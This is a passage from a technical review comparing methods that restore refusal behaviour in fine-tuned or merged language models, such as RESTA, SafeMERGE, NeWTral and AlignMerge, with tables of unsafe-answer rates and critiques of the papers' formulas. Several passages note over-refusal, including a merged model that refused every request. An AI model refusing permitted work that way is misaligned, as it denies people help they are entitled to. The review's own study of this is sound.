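The merged model beat the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task in nine of the twelve cases and never scored more than 0.3 points lower. Its unsafe rate on HEx-PHI was lower in ten cases. The medical Llama model improved the most, from unsafe answers on about 128 of the 330 prompts to about 13. Many of the other fine-tuned models had lost little safety, so merging had little room to improve it.

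The merge also restored safety only partly. Before any fine-tuning, Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.22 per cent of the HEx-PHI prompts and Qwen to 9.09 per cent. After the merge, the reasoning models still gave unsafe answers to 6.38 and 12.32 per cent. In some categories of harm, safety did not improve at all.

On the medical Llama model, the SLERP merge left 24.26 per cent of the HEx-PHI answers unsafe and the DARE merge left 23.41 per cent, compared with 4.06 per cent for the linear merge. SLERP is nearly identical to a linear merge when two models are this close, so the gap probably comes from a difference in λ. The SLERP merge scored 57.89 on the medical task, half a point above the linear merge, so a larger λ may have scored best on the validation data. If so, the larger λ raised the task score by half a point and the share of unsafe answers by 20 percentage points. Hammoud and colleagues'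 medical merges showed the same danger in choosing a ratio by task score alone.

The task scores are a limited test of domain knowledge. The medical similarity score is higher for answers that resemble a doctor's reply, whether or not the advice is right. Qwen's reasoning score rose by almost 42 points after training on a few thousand examples, which suggests that it mainly learned the expected answer format. When merging shrinks the changes from fine-tuning, a model may keep that format but lose facts it learned in the same training.

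Farn and colleagues compared merging against dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting. They report that dropout and weight decay generally helped slightly, but both made safety worse in the Llama reasoning runs, where 36 per cent of HEx-PHI answers were unsafe with dropout and 31 per cent with weight decay. Merging also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow instructions about format and length, as measured by IFEval. In further runs on Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion, merging reduced unsafe answers at every size. The researchers did not test jailbreaks or false refusals.

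### RESTA

Shrinking e weakens everything that task training changed, useful or not. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models Are Homer Simpson!*, instead keep e and add a separate safety vector, s. They call the method RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic":

repaired model = fine-tuned model + γ·s = base + c + e + γ·s

This approach treats e as a mixture of useful task changes and an unwanted step away from safety. Adding γ·s cancels that step if γ matches its size.

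Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate s as the difference between the chat model and a copy that has lost its refusals but kept its general abilities. The chat vector would be a poor choice for s because chat training teaches helpfulness as well as refusal. They compute s once for each type of fine-tuning and reuse it for every task. A second version of the method first applies DARE to e with a drop rate of 30 per cent. They set γ to 0.5 throughout.

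Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned separately on five datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and school mathematics. Each fine-tune was run twice, once with low-rank adapters and once by training all the weights. GPT-4 judged whether the models' answers to four sets of harmful questions were safe. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe, averaged over the five models.

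| Test | Chat model | Adapter: fine-tuned | Adapter: RESTA | Adapter: RESTA with DARE | All weights: fine-tuned | All weights: RESTA | All weights: RESTA with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 | 12.17 | 22.16 | 4.68 | 4.34 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.53 | 18.21 | 5.85 | 5.44 | 10.60 | 1.54 | 2.16 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.51 | 29.74 | 10.28 | 8.58 | 12.03 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| DangerousQA | 1.51 | 7.83 | 2.46 | 1.41 | 4.84 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

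RESTA removed, on average, more than half of the unsafe answers on every test, and more than three-quarters when the team had trained all the weights. It was less effective for programming, where the adapter-trained model still gave unsafe answers to 20.93 per cent of the CatQA questions, down from 46.39 per cent.

CatQA is the least independent of the four tests because 100 of its 550 questions were used to estimate the safety vector. The gains on the other three tests are better evidence that the vector works on new questions.

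DARE helped little. Without the safety vector, it lowered the adapter models' CatQA rate only from 33.57 to 31.50 per cent. Adding it to the vector lowered the adapter models' rates by a further 0.4 to 1.7 points but raised two of the four rates for the fully fine-tuned models.

The task losses were small, as the next table shows. The Chinese and English tests consist of questions about causes and effects, and the Hindi test measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The programming scores come from HumanEval and the mathematics scores from GSM8K.

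| Model | Chinese | Hindi | English | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 61.40 | 35.62 | 87.00 | 11.59 | 22.74 |
| Adapter: fine-tuned | 65.00 | 41.49 | 90.00 | 15.85 | 26.38 |
| Adapter: RESTA | 64.20 | 40.64 | 89.00 | 14.63 | 26.38 |
| Adapter: RESTA with DARE | 63.00 | 40.72 | 89.00 | 15.24 | 25.47 |
| All weights: fine-tuned | 65.80 | 43.17 | 90.00 | 18.29 | 31.39 |
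| All weights: RESTA | 65.80 | 42.97 | 90.00 | 17.68 | 31.84 |
| All weights: RESTA with DARE | 65.20 | 42.97 | 91.00 | 16.46 | 32.83 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA reduced task performance by an average of 2.41 per cent for adapters and 0.47 per cent for full training. These figures match relative losses, but in absolute terms the average losses were 0.77 and 0.07 points, respectively. The largest single loss without DARE was in programming and is equivalent to two of HumanEval's 164 problems.

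The safety vector, estimated from English questions, worked less well in other languages. RESTA lowered the adapter models' unsafe rate from 55.13 to 37.78 per cent on a Chinese translation of CatQA, and from 53.59 to 27.39 per cent on a Vietnamese translation. Llama 2 chat's unsafe rate was 15.32 per cent in Chinese and 10.20 per cent in Vietnamese. The printed rates after RESTA for the fully trained models in Chinese match those for the adapter models in Vietnamese to two decimal places, although the rates before RESTA differ, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

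### How SafeMERGE chooses layers

RESTA and interpolation both change the whole model. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changes only the layers where task training seems to have departed from the chat model's safety training. It also needs a safe partner, which is a copy of the parent chat model with extra safety training. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned this copy on 100 to 2,500 public examples of harmful prompts with safe answers and kept the safest version. The same partner can be used for many tasks.

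The test for each layer has four steps.

1. Take V, the chat vector for that layer.
2. Build the matrix C = V·Vᵀ/‖V‖. Multiplying a weight change by C emphasises the directions that chat training changed most.
3. Compute ρ, the cosine between the task's weight change in that layer and the same change multiplied by C.
4. If ρ is below a threshold τ, replace the layer's task change with a weighted average of the task change and the safe partner's change. Otherwise leave it alone.

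For example, suppose a layer has two output directions and chat training changed only the first, so that V = (1, 0). A task change of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0) after multiplication by C, and ρ is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeMERGE merges this layer. If the task change were (0.8, 0.6), ρ would be 0.8 and SafeMERGE would leave the layer as it is.

This test cannot distinguish a task change from its reverse, because reversing the sign of the change also reverses the sign of its product with C and leaves the cosine the same. In the example, (−0.8, −0.6) also gives ρ = 0.8 and passes, even though it runs directly against chat training. By its formula, the test can detect only updates that are orthogonal to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues write that it also detects opposed ones. Detecting reversed chat training therefore cannot explain the good results.

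SafeMERGE worked best with thresholds of 0.7 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.65 for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. At a threshold of around 0.7, it merged 28 of the 64 adapted weight matrices (which it calls "layers") in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models, leaving about half of the adapter unchanged. In the merged layers, the change learned from task fine-tuning kept a weight of 0.7 or 0.8. Merging only eight layers still greatly reduced unsafe answers.

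### SafeMERGE against full merging and RESTA

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned these three models and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and PubMedQA. They measured harm with DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, using Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. Each table cell gives task accuracy, then the unsafe rate on DirectHarm, both in per cent.

| Model and task | Chat model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Full merge | SafeMERGE |
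|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 22.67 / 5.00 | 27.37 / 27.80 | 24.94 / 7.50 | 25.90 / 9.50 | 26.96 / 7.50 |
| Llama 2, PubMedQA | 55.20 / 5.00 | 72.60 / 12.50 | 57.10 / 5.80 | 64.50 / 8.10 | 72.20 / 8.10 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 73.80 / 11.30 | 78.24 / 28.30 | 74.20 / 11.90 | 77.10 / 13.50 | 78.50 / 8.80 |
| Llama 3.1, PubMedQA | 74.40 / 11.30 | 78.80 / 23.50 | 75.70 / 10.30 | 77.40 / 14.20 | 79.00 / 9.10 |
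| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 58.38 / 18.20 | 70.13 / 25.30 | 60.73 / 18.80 | 69.30 / 17.40 | 72.90 / 8.20 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 73.60 / 18.20 | 79.60 / 26.00 | 75.80 / 18.50 | 78.50 / 17.60 | 80.30 / 8.50 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 54.60 / 14.20 | 77.00 / 22.10 | 56.30 / 18.30 | 65.70 / 17.70 | 78.40 / 10.10 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 73.20 / 14.20 | 78.80 / 20.20 | 74.20 / 15.70 | 77.60 / 14.90 | 79.50 / 11.10 |

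SafeMERGE had the highest task accuracy of the three repairs in every row and never fell more than 0.41 points below the fine-tuned model. It usually had the lowest unsafe rate too. RESTA had a lower unsafe rate in some of the Llama 2 results, including PubMedQA (5.80 per cent compared with 8.10), but on PubMedQA it removed nearly all the model's gains from medical training.

The safe partner explains part of this lead. In six of the eight rows, SafeMERGE was safer than the original chat model, which would not be expected from merging with that chat model. The Qwen-2 chat model gave unsafe answers to 18.20 per cent of the DirectHarm prompts, but extra training on 500 safety examples lowered this to 6.80 per cent. Merging the same safe partner into every layer, which happens when τ = 1, is a fairer test of choosing layers. Charts for three of the models on GSM8K show that safety improves and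 task accuracy falls as τ rises, so choosing layers did protect the task score.

The full merge in the table may also differ from the one that Farn and colleagues tested. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the method to Farn and colleagues but print its formula as fine-tuned model + 0.5·chat model. Farn and colleagues' coefficients sum to 1, but these sum to 1.5, which would multiply the pretrained weights by 1.5 and probably ruin the model. The scores show no such damage, so the actual calculation was probably different, and readers cannot tell how much it shrank the task changes.

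RESTA's task losses here are much larger than in the original study. On GSM8K, with the same Llama 2 chat model, Bhardwaj and colleagues' adapter lost no accuracy, while Djuhera and colleagues' version lost about half of the gain from fine-tuning. They had to estimate the safety vector from different data because the original data was unavailable, which could explain the difference.

Djuhera and colleagues chose their settings on the same test prompts they used for the final scores. To check for overfitting, they repeated the search for Llama 3.1 on a fifth of the GSM8K data and found a similar threshold and similar scores on the rest. Their telecommunications experiments are a broader check because they reused the earlier thresholds. On three sets of telecommunications questions, SafeMERGE stayed within 0.7 points of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while the full merge lost 3.2 to 9.7 points.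 SafeMERGE also had a lower DirectHarm rate than the full merge and RESTA for all four models on all three sets.

The strongest alternative to SafeMERGE was mixing safety examples into the original fine-tuning. With 2,500 such examples, Llama 3.1 scored 77.40 on GSM8K and 12.50 per cent of its DirectHarm answers were unsafe. With SafeMERGE, it scored 78.50 and 8.80 per cent were unsafe. Mixing in safety examples also requires access to the training process, whereas SafeMERGE works on a finished adapter.

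More elaborate merge rules did not help. DARE gave almost the same results as the linear merge, while TIES often returned task accuracy to roughly the chat model's level. A second classifier, ShieldGemma, gave unsafe rates close to Llama Guard 3's. As in the interpolation study, the team tested neither jailbreaks nor false refusals. Testing for false refusals matters more here because the safe partner was further trained on safe answers to harmful prompts, which could make it refuse too readily.

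### Earlier repairs on adapters from eight domains

*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for such repairs. It proposes a competing method, NeWTral, and compares it with four earlier ones on adapters for academic subjects, biomedicine, chemistry, finance, law, mathematics, medicine and physics. Unlike the other studies here, it includes harmful questions specific to each domain.

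NeWTral is a neural network that takes an adapter's weights as input and outputs corrected weights. Arazzi and colleagues trained it on pairs of adapters, one trained on domain data alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. A user can then repair a downloaded adapter without any training data, but each base model needs its own version of NeWTral.

The earlier methods use the weights to separate safety from task skill. Safe LoRA, which inspired the layer test in SafeMERGE, projects an adapter's changes onto a safety subspace. SPLoRA removes the layers that differ most from an aligned reference, and CSULoRA weakens the adapter to bring it closer to the nearest safe update. SaLoRA applies its constraint during training, so it is not strictly a repair. The table gives the unsafe rate, averaged over three automatic judges, and knowledge retention, which measures how closely answers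 to harmless questions match those of the unrepaired adapter.

| Method | Model under the adapter | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after (%) | Relative reduction (%) | Knowledge retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Pretrained base | 71.39 | 53.71 | 24.8 | 65.59 |
| SaLoRA | Chat model | 54.14 | 54.48 | −0.6 | 64.95 |
| SPLoRA | Chat model | 54.14 | 46.78 | 13.6 | 73.18 |
| CSULoRA | Chat model | 54.14 | 43.63 | 19.4 | 68.02 |
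| NeWTral | Pretrained base | 71.39 | 10.46 | 85.4 | 87.35 |

Arazzi and colleagues did not test interpolation, RESTA or SafeMERGE, so these results do not show that merging with a chat parent fails. In their main setting, the adapters are attached to pretrained base models that never learned to refuse. Interpolating such a model with its parent gives base + λ·d, where d is the adapter's domain changes, so there is no chat vector to recover. The aim is to give the adapter the refusal behavior it would have learned if its training had included safety data.

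SPLoRA and CSULoRA achieved little even with a chat model as the base. Heavier training may be one reason. Arazzi and colleagues report training rank-32 adapters for up to 500 epochs with early stopping, while Farn and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for 500 steps. Safe LoRA's results also vary between chat models. In Djuhera and colleagues' tests, it cut the DirectHarm rate after GSM8K training from 27.80 to 10.20 per cent for Llama 2, but only from 25.30 to 22.30 per cent for Qwen-2.

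Arazzi and colleagues attribute the poor results to the lack of a common safety direction. For each domain in Qwen2.5-7B, they subtracted the unsafe adapter's changes from those of its safety-trained counterpart. The average cosine similarity between the differences for different domains was only 0.028. They conclude that no fixed direction can repair every adapter.

Their own results weaken that inference. One of NeWTral's two component networks moved adapters in directions that had a cosine of 0.10 with the measured safety differences, yet it lowered the Llama Guard unsafe rate of adapters on Gemma-2-9B from 63.0 to 11.9 per cent. A correction can evidently restore refusals without closely matching the difference between two trained adapters. RESTA's single vector also worked across five kinds of fine-tuning, though all five used the same chat model. A useful control would be the cosine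 between safety differences from two datasets in the same domain, because separately trained adapters may differ considerably even when they behave alike.

NeWTral did less well on adapters published by others. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from a public hub and tested them with 1,000 harmful prompts. NeWTral reduced the share of coherent harmful answers from 49.2 to 34.9 per cent, but two of the adapters became slightly less safe.

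## Comparisons that treat safety as one of several merged experts

RESTA, SafeMERGE and NeWTral repair one specialist model at a time. Three other studies put a safety-trained model into a pool with experts in mathematics, code and other skills, then merge the pool under the same conditions. In MergeBench and a study of Qwen 3.5 models, the safety expert was fine-tuned to handle harmful prompts and little else. A chat vector also carries instruction following and conversational format, so these results only partly apply to chat vectors.

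### MergeBench

In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained 40 experts to compare merge rules. They started from the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3.2 3B and Llama-3.1 8B. From each of these eight models they trained five experts, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They did not use public checkpoints because these vary in quality and often combine several skills, which makes it hard to see how one skill interferes with another.

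The safety experts trained on about 348,000 examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two datasets that include harmful prompts, jailbreaks and harmless requests. When the starting model is pretrained, this narrow training is the main source of refusals in the pool. When the starting model is instruction-tuned, every expert already contains the full-strength official chat vector, and the safety expert's changes are added to it, much as in RESTA. Neither case requires a merge to add a chat vector to a model that lacks one.

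He and colleagues tested eight merge rules. Four have appeared in earlier cases: the equal average (also called a model soup), task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The others use more information about the experts:

- Fisher merging gives more influence to weights that strongly affect an expert's predictions.
- RegMean uses sample data to keep each layer's outputs close to those of the experts.
- Consensus TA keeps only the changes that matter to at least two tasks, so it could discard changes that only the safety expert needs.
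- Localize-and-Stitch finds the weights most relevant to each task and merges only those.

An equal average of five experts applies each expert's changes at one-fifth strength. Task arithmetic used one coefficient for all five, chosen from ten values between 0.1 and 1. Its runs therefore never gave safety a larger coefficient than mathematics or code, and the benchmark contains no sweep of the merge ratio.

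He and colleagues measure how much of the experts' skill the merged model keeps by dividing its score in each domain by that domain's expert's score, then averaging the five results. A value of 100 means the merged model matches its experts on average. The table shows five of the rules.

| Starting model | Equal average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
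| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 91.8 | 100.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 91.7 |
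| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 88.8 | 95.1 |

Merging preserved more of the experts' skill in the larger pretrained models and in the instruction-tuned ones. He et al. write that merges of the 8B and 9B pretrained models consistently recover over 90 per cent of it, but for Llama-3.1-8B only the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch did. They suggest that merging works better from instruction-tuned models because the experts share a longer training history and so end up closer together. Instruction-tuned models also score higher partly because they can already do much of what the five tests require, so a merge that changed almost nothing would still score well.

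The ranking of the rules may not hold for checkpoints from different developers. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested six merging methods on four base models, each with twelve fine-tuned checkpoints whose training goals could overlap or conflict. Only task arithmetic reliably improved performance.

Smaller coefficients helped the merged models retain general knowledge, which He and colleagues measured with tests outside the five domains, including PubMedQA. But a smaller coefficient also weakens the safety expert's changes, so a developer who starts from a pretrained model has to balance general knowledge against safety. Training one model on the data from all five domains generally gave better scores in those domains than merging did, but the model lost more general knowledge.

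### Safety scores behind the average

He and colleagues report no separate safety scores, and safety counts for a fifth of each average. The best Llama-3.1-8B merge kept 91.7 per cent of its experts' performance on average. If it lost nothing in the other four domains, its safety score could have been as low as 58.5 per cent of the safety expert's. The safety score could have been even lower if the merge outperformed the expert in one of those domains.

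Three of the four safety tests, WildGuardTest, HarmBench and DoAnythingNow (a set of jailbreaks), count refusals. The fourth, XSTest, also covers false refusals. According to *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026), which uses MergeBench experts, an XSTest answer is correct if the model complies with a safe prompt or refuses an unsafe one. Counting only refusals can be misleading. *LED-Merging* describes merging an instruction-following model with a code model, which produced a model that refused every request and scored only 6.20 on a programming test.

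*Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) gives separate safety scores for merges built on some of the same starting models. It lists the scores after its own correction and the change the correction made. The table below shows the plain merges' scores, in per cent, calculated by subtracting that change.

| Starting model and rule | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DoAnythingNow | XSTest | Average |
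|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, linear | 48.9 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 49.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, task arithmetic | 48.3 | 39.4 | 22.0 | 57.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TIES | 49.5 | 43.1 | 28.0 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DARE | 48.1 | 43.8 | 28.3 | 58.3 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear | 82.4 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, task arithmetic | 77.3 | 76.6 | 55.0 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
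| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIES | 80.7 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 84.2 | 77.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, linear | 74.7 | 81.0 | 56.7 | 83.4 | 73.9 |

The starting model mattered far more than the merge rule. On pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, the four rules gave average scores within three points of each other, and each merged model refused fewer than half of the jailbreaks. The merge on Gemma-2-2B-it, which had already received chat training, scored about 30 points higher. Gemma is the smaller model, so size cannot explain the gap, but the two models also come from different families.

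On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the linear merge resisted 74.3 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 55.0 per cent for task arithmetic. This is probably because averaging makes smaller changes to a model that already refuses harmful requests, while task arithmetic can add the skill experts' changes at greater strength.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) provides further evidence that refusals can come from sources other than a safety expert. In one set of results, all ten pairs from a pool of five experts refused between 79.7 and 84.0 per cent of WildGuard prompts. Each expert appears in only four pairs, so a single safety expert cannot account for the refusals in the other six. The most obvious source is the starting model that the experts share.

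The model pools in *SLIM* (2026) would allow a direct comparison of a narrow safety expert with a chat model. For each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they contain MergeBench's safety expert and the official chat model, both derived from the same pretrained model. Adding each one's weight changes separately to the same mathematics expert would show how their effects on refusals and mathematical skill differ.

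### Longer training in the Qwen 3.5 study

MergeBench merged every expert after a fixed training schedule. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) of Amazon Web Services varied the length of training. They used Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters and the same five domains as MergeBench. They trained each expert as a low-rank adapter on 10,000 examples.

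The safety expert is again a narrow fine-tune, this time on BeaverTails. It is unclear from the set-up whether the starting checkpoints had received chat training, so it is harder to tell how many refusals came from the safety adapter.

For each expert, Kozodoi and colleagues found the training step, which they call T*, at which error on held-out data was lowest. They then saved the adapter at eight points from 0.25 to 5 times T*, so the last checkpoints had trained far beyond the usual stopping point. Each merge combined all five adapters, each trained for the same multiple of its own T*.

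They tested simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE-TIES and greedy soup, which adds experts one at a time and keeps each one only if it improves the merged model's held-out score. Accuracy on mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual questions depended on both the rule and the length of training:

- Simple averaging worked best with experts trained for less than T*. By 5 × T*, average accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 points, and in some domains, such as mathematics, by as much as 45.
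- TIES worked best with overtrained experts. Its accuracy peaked at 1.5 to 3 times T* in the two smaller models and at 3 to 5 times T* in the 4B model, 2.5 to 8.7 points above its score at T*.
- DARE-TIES changed little with training length, and task arithmetic fell between averaging and TIES, with its largest losses in mathematics.

Longer training therefore makes an expert worse for averaging but can make it better for TIES. An earlier study by Horoi and colleagues found that overtraining also hurt TIES and DARE, but it used image models and older text models. Kozodoi and colleagues think their larger models and higher-rank adapters may explain the difference.

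They measured safety as the percentage of HarmBench prompts each merged model refused, and left this score out of the accuracy average. The table gives the refusal rates for the two larger models at five of the eight training lengths.

| Model and rule | 0.25 × T* | 1 × T* | 2 × T* | 3 × T* | 5 × T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, simple averaging | 5.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 2B, task arithmetic | 9.5 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
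| 2B, TIES | 35.0 | 36.0 | 20.5 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| 2B, DARE-TIES | 34.0 | 37.5 | 36.0 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| 4B, simple averaging | 24.0 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| 4B, task arithmetic | 49.0 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| 4B, TIES | 51.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| 4B, DARE-TIES | 50.0 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 61.5 |

In the 4B model, safety followed the same pattern as accuracy. Averaging lost most of its refusals with overtrained experts, while TIES gained 15 points between T* and 3 × T*. In the 2B model, TIES accuracy peaked somewhere between 1.5 × T* and 3 × T*, but its refusal rate fell from 36.0 per cent at T* to 27.0 per cent at 1.5 × T* and 16.5 per cent at 3 × T*. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the recipe that helps accuracy also strengthens safety, but a developer who followed it with TIES at 2B could lose more than half of the refusals.

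In the 0.8B model, no rule got above 24 per cent and there was no clear trend. All the rates are multiples of 0.5, which suggests the test used 200 prompts. With so few, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance, but the large drop for TIES at 2B is unlikely to be.

Simple averaging probably produced so few refusals because it applied the safety adapter at one-fifth strength. TIES usually averages fewer than five changes at each weight, so it shrinks them less. Similarly, Chinese-LLaMA lost most of its safety when Huang and colleagues halved the chat vector. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging was the safest of the three rules, presumably because the starting model already refused harmful requests.

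Kozodoi and colleagues offer a different explanation as a hypothesis, based on how random forests work. Overtrained experts differ more from each other, and TIES removes small or conflicting changes before averaging, which may filter out noise while keeping the useful changes. They also measured how much the error rises along the straight line between pairs of experts. This rise was larger after more training but stayed moderate, so overtraining had not pushed the adapters too far apart to merge.

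Because training time increased for all five adapters at once, the results do not show which one caused a change in refusals. The safety adapter could have become worse, or the other four could have interfered with it more. Holding the safety adapter at T* while training the others longer would separate these effects. This setup would also be closer to an ordinary chat-vector merge, in which the chat model is fixed and only the domain checkpoint's training can vary.

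Even the best merge failed to refuse 31.5 per cent of the prompts. Some of those answers may still have been harmless, because BeaverTails contains safe answers that are not refusals, and an adapter trained on them could learn to respond safely without refusing. The study's refusal table has no score for the safety expert alone, so it does not show how much of that expert's behaviour the merges preserved. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it does not measure false refusals.

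Greedy soup, which chooses experts by accuracy, never achieved a refusal rate above 23 per cent, even at 4B. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that it may drop the safety expert when that expert lowers accuracy in the other domains.

### How AlignMerge limits changes that affect safety

Roy and colleagues designed AlignMerge, released in December 2025, to stop a merge from changing a chat model in ways that affect its safety. It starts from an instruction-tuned model, called the anchor, and combines it with a separate safety-aligned model and one or two skill experts. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a small change in the weights affects a model's predictions.

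1. Write the merged model as the anchor plus a change δ, which the method has to choose.
2. Collect safety prompts with completions. For each pair, compute the gradient g, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the log-probability of the completion.
3. Average the products g·gᵀ over all the pairs. This gives a matrix F. For a small δ, the number δᵀFδ is the average squared change in log-probability on the safety examples.
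4. Find the directions in which F is largest. Together they form the "alignment subspace". Roy and colleagues mention about 2,000 gradients and 64 directions as typical.
5. Choose the δ that minimises

Σ wₖ·‖δ − Δₖ‖² + λ₁·(Pδ)ᵀF(Pδ) + λ₂·max(0, A_min − A)²

Here Δₖ is model k minus the anchor, and wₖ is model k's share of the merge. The first term keeps the merged model close to the models being combined, measuring distance with a second Fisher matrix computed from ordinary task data. P keeps only the part of δ that lies in the alignment subspace, so the second term penalises movement there. The third term applies only if the alignment score A falls below a target, A_min.

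Suppose a model has two weights, only the first weight affects safety, and its F value is 4. The average of the Δₖ is (1, 1). If λ₁ = 1, the first term uses ordinary distance, and the third term has no shortfall, then the best δ is (0.2, 1). The merge applies the full average change to the second weight but only a fifth of the average change to the first. This penalty can protect particular directions within a layer, whereas SafeMERGE protects whole layers.

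Without the last two terms, the solution is a weighted average of the models. Any advantage over a linear merge must therefore come from the penalty, the target or the weights wₖ, which AlignMerge sets higher for models with better alignment scores.

### Results against plain merging

The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B. Toxicity is the percentage of toxic answers, and the judge score is another language model's rating of alignment. AQI is the Alignment Quality Index, a score based on the model's internal activations.

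| Model | AQI | Toxicity (%) | Judge score | Instructions | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned anchor | 0.62 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Safety-aligned model | 0.78 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 74.6 | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| Expert 1 | 0.55 | 25.8 | 6.9 | 82.4 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Expert 2 | 0.57 | 24.1 | 7.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 82.2 |
| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
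| Task arithmetic | 0.60 | 21.9 | 7.1 | 82.7 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| TIES | 0.67 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 80.6 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| AlignMerge without the penalty | 0.70 | 14.7 | 7.7 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| AlignMerge without the target | 0.71 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 81.0 |

Compared with the plain average, AlignMerge cut toxicity from 22.7 to 8.3 per cent with no loss on the three skill measures. Average toxicity across Mistral, Qwen 2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 models fell from 23.4 to 8.9 per cent, and skill scores again hardly changed. For Llama, the method scored slightly below Expert 2 on all three skills, although Roy and colleagues say that it matches or exceeds the best expert. The 0.1-point loss they report is evidently measured against Expert 1.

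Roy and colleagues also report better results than SafeMERGE and a method they call MergeAlign. They describe SafeMERGE as choosing between the task change and the safety change in each layer, but Djuhera and colleagues' version blends the two. There is also confusion over MergeAlign, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the original methods.

The stated formula does not fully explain the gains. The penalty squares the change, so it penalizes a move towards greater safety as much as a move away from it. It should therefore keep the merged model near the anchor's level of safety, yet AlignMerge ended up much safer than the anchor. AlignMerge also moved 0.16 units along the alignment directions, nearly as far as the safety-aligned model, which moved 0.18.

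The effect of the target is harder to explain. The paper sets it at or below the anchor's AQI, which is 0.62 for Llama. The merged model already scored 0.71 without the target, so the third term should have been zero and had no effect. In the reported results, however, adding the term raised AQI to 0.77 and cut toxicity from 13.9 to 8.3 per cent. The experiments may have used a higher target than the formula allows.

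### Reliance on the Alignment Quality Index

Roy and colleagues compute AQI by comparing a model's internal activations for safe and unsafe examples. The score is high when the two groups form tight clusters that are far apart. Some of the AlignMerge team also helped develop the index.

The method uses AQI as the alignment score in its target and to help choose safety examples for F, and can also use it to set each model's share of the merge. A high AQI for the finished model is therefore weak evidence of success. Toxicity and the judge score are more independent, and both improved, although toxicity measures only wording. The paper reports refusal rates in an appendix, not in the main results.

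Well-separated activations also do not guarantee refusals, as Aziz and colleagues argue from their tests in low-resource languages. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that rare jailbreaks may hardly affect AQI and that they did no large-scale human red teaming.

The AlignMerge paper warns that a plain refusal rate can hide over-refusal, but none of the measures in its main results counts false refusals separately. A model could refuse a harmless question about drug doses and still get a good toxicity score. The paper lists medicine, finance and law among the areas its tests do not yet cover, so the reported gains do not show that AlignMerge would give a medical model the right balance between caution and usefulness.

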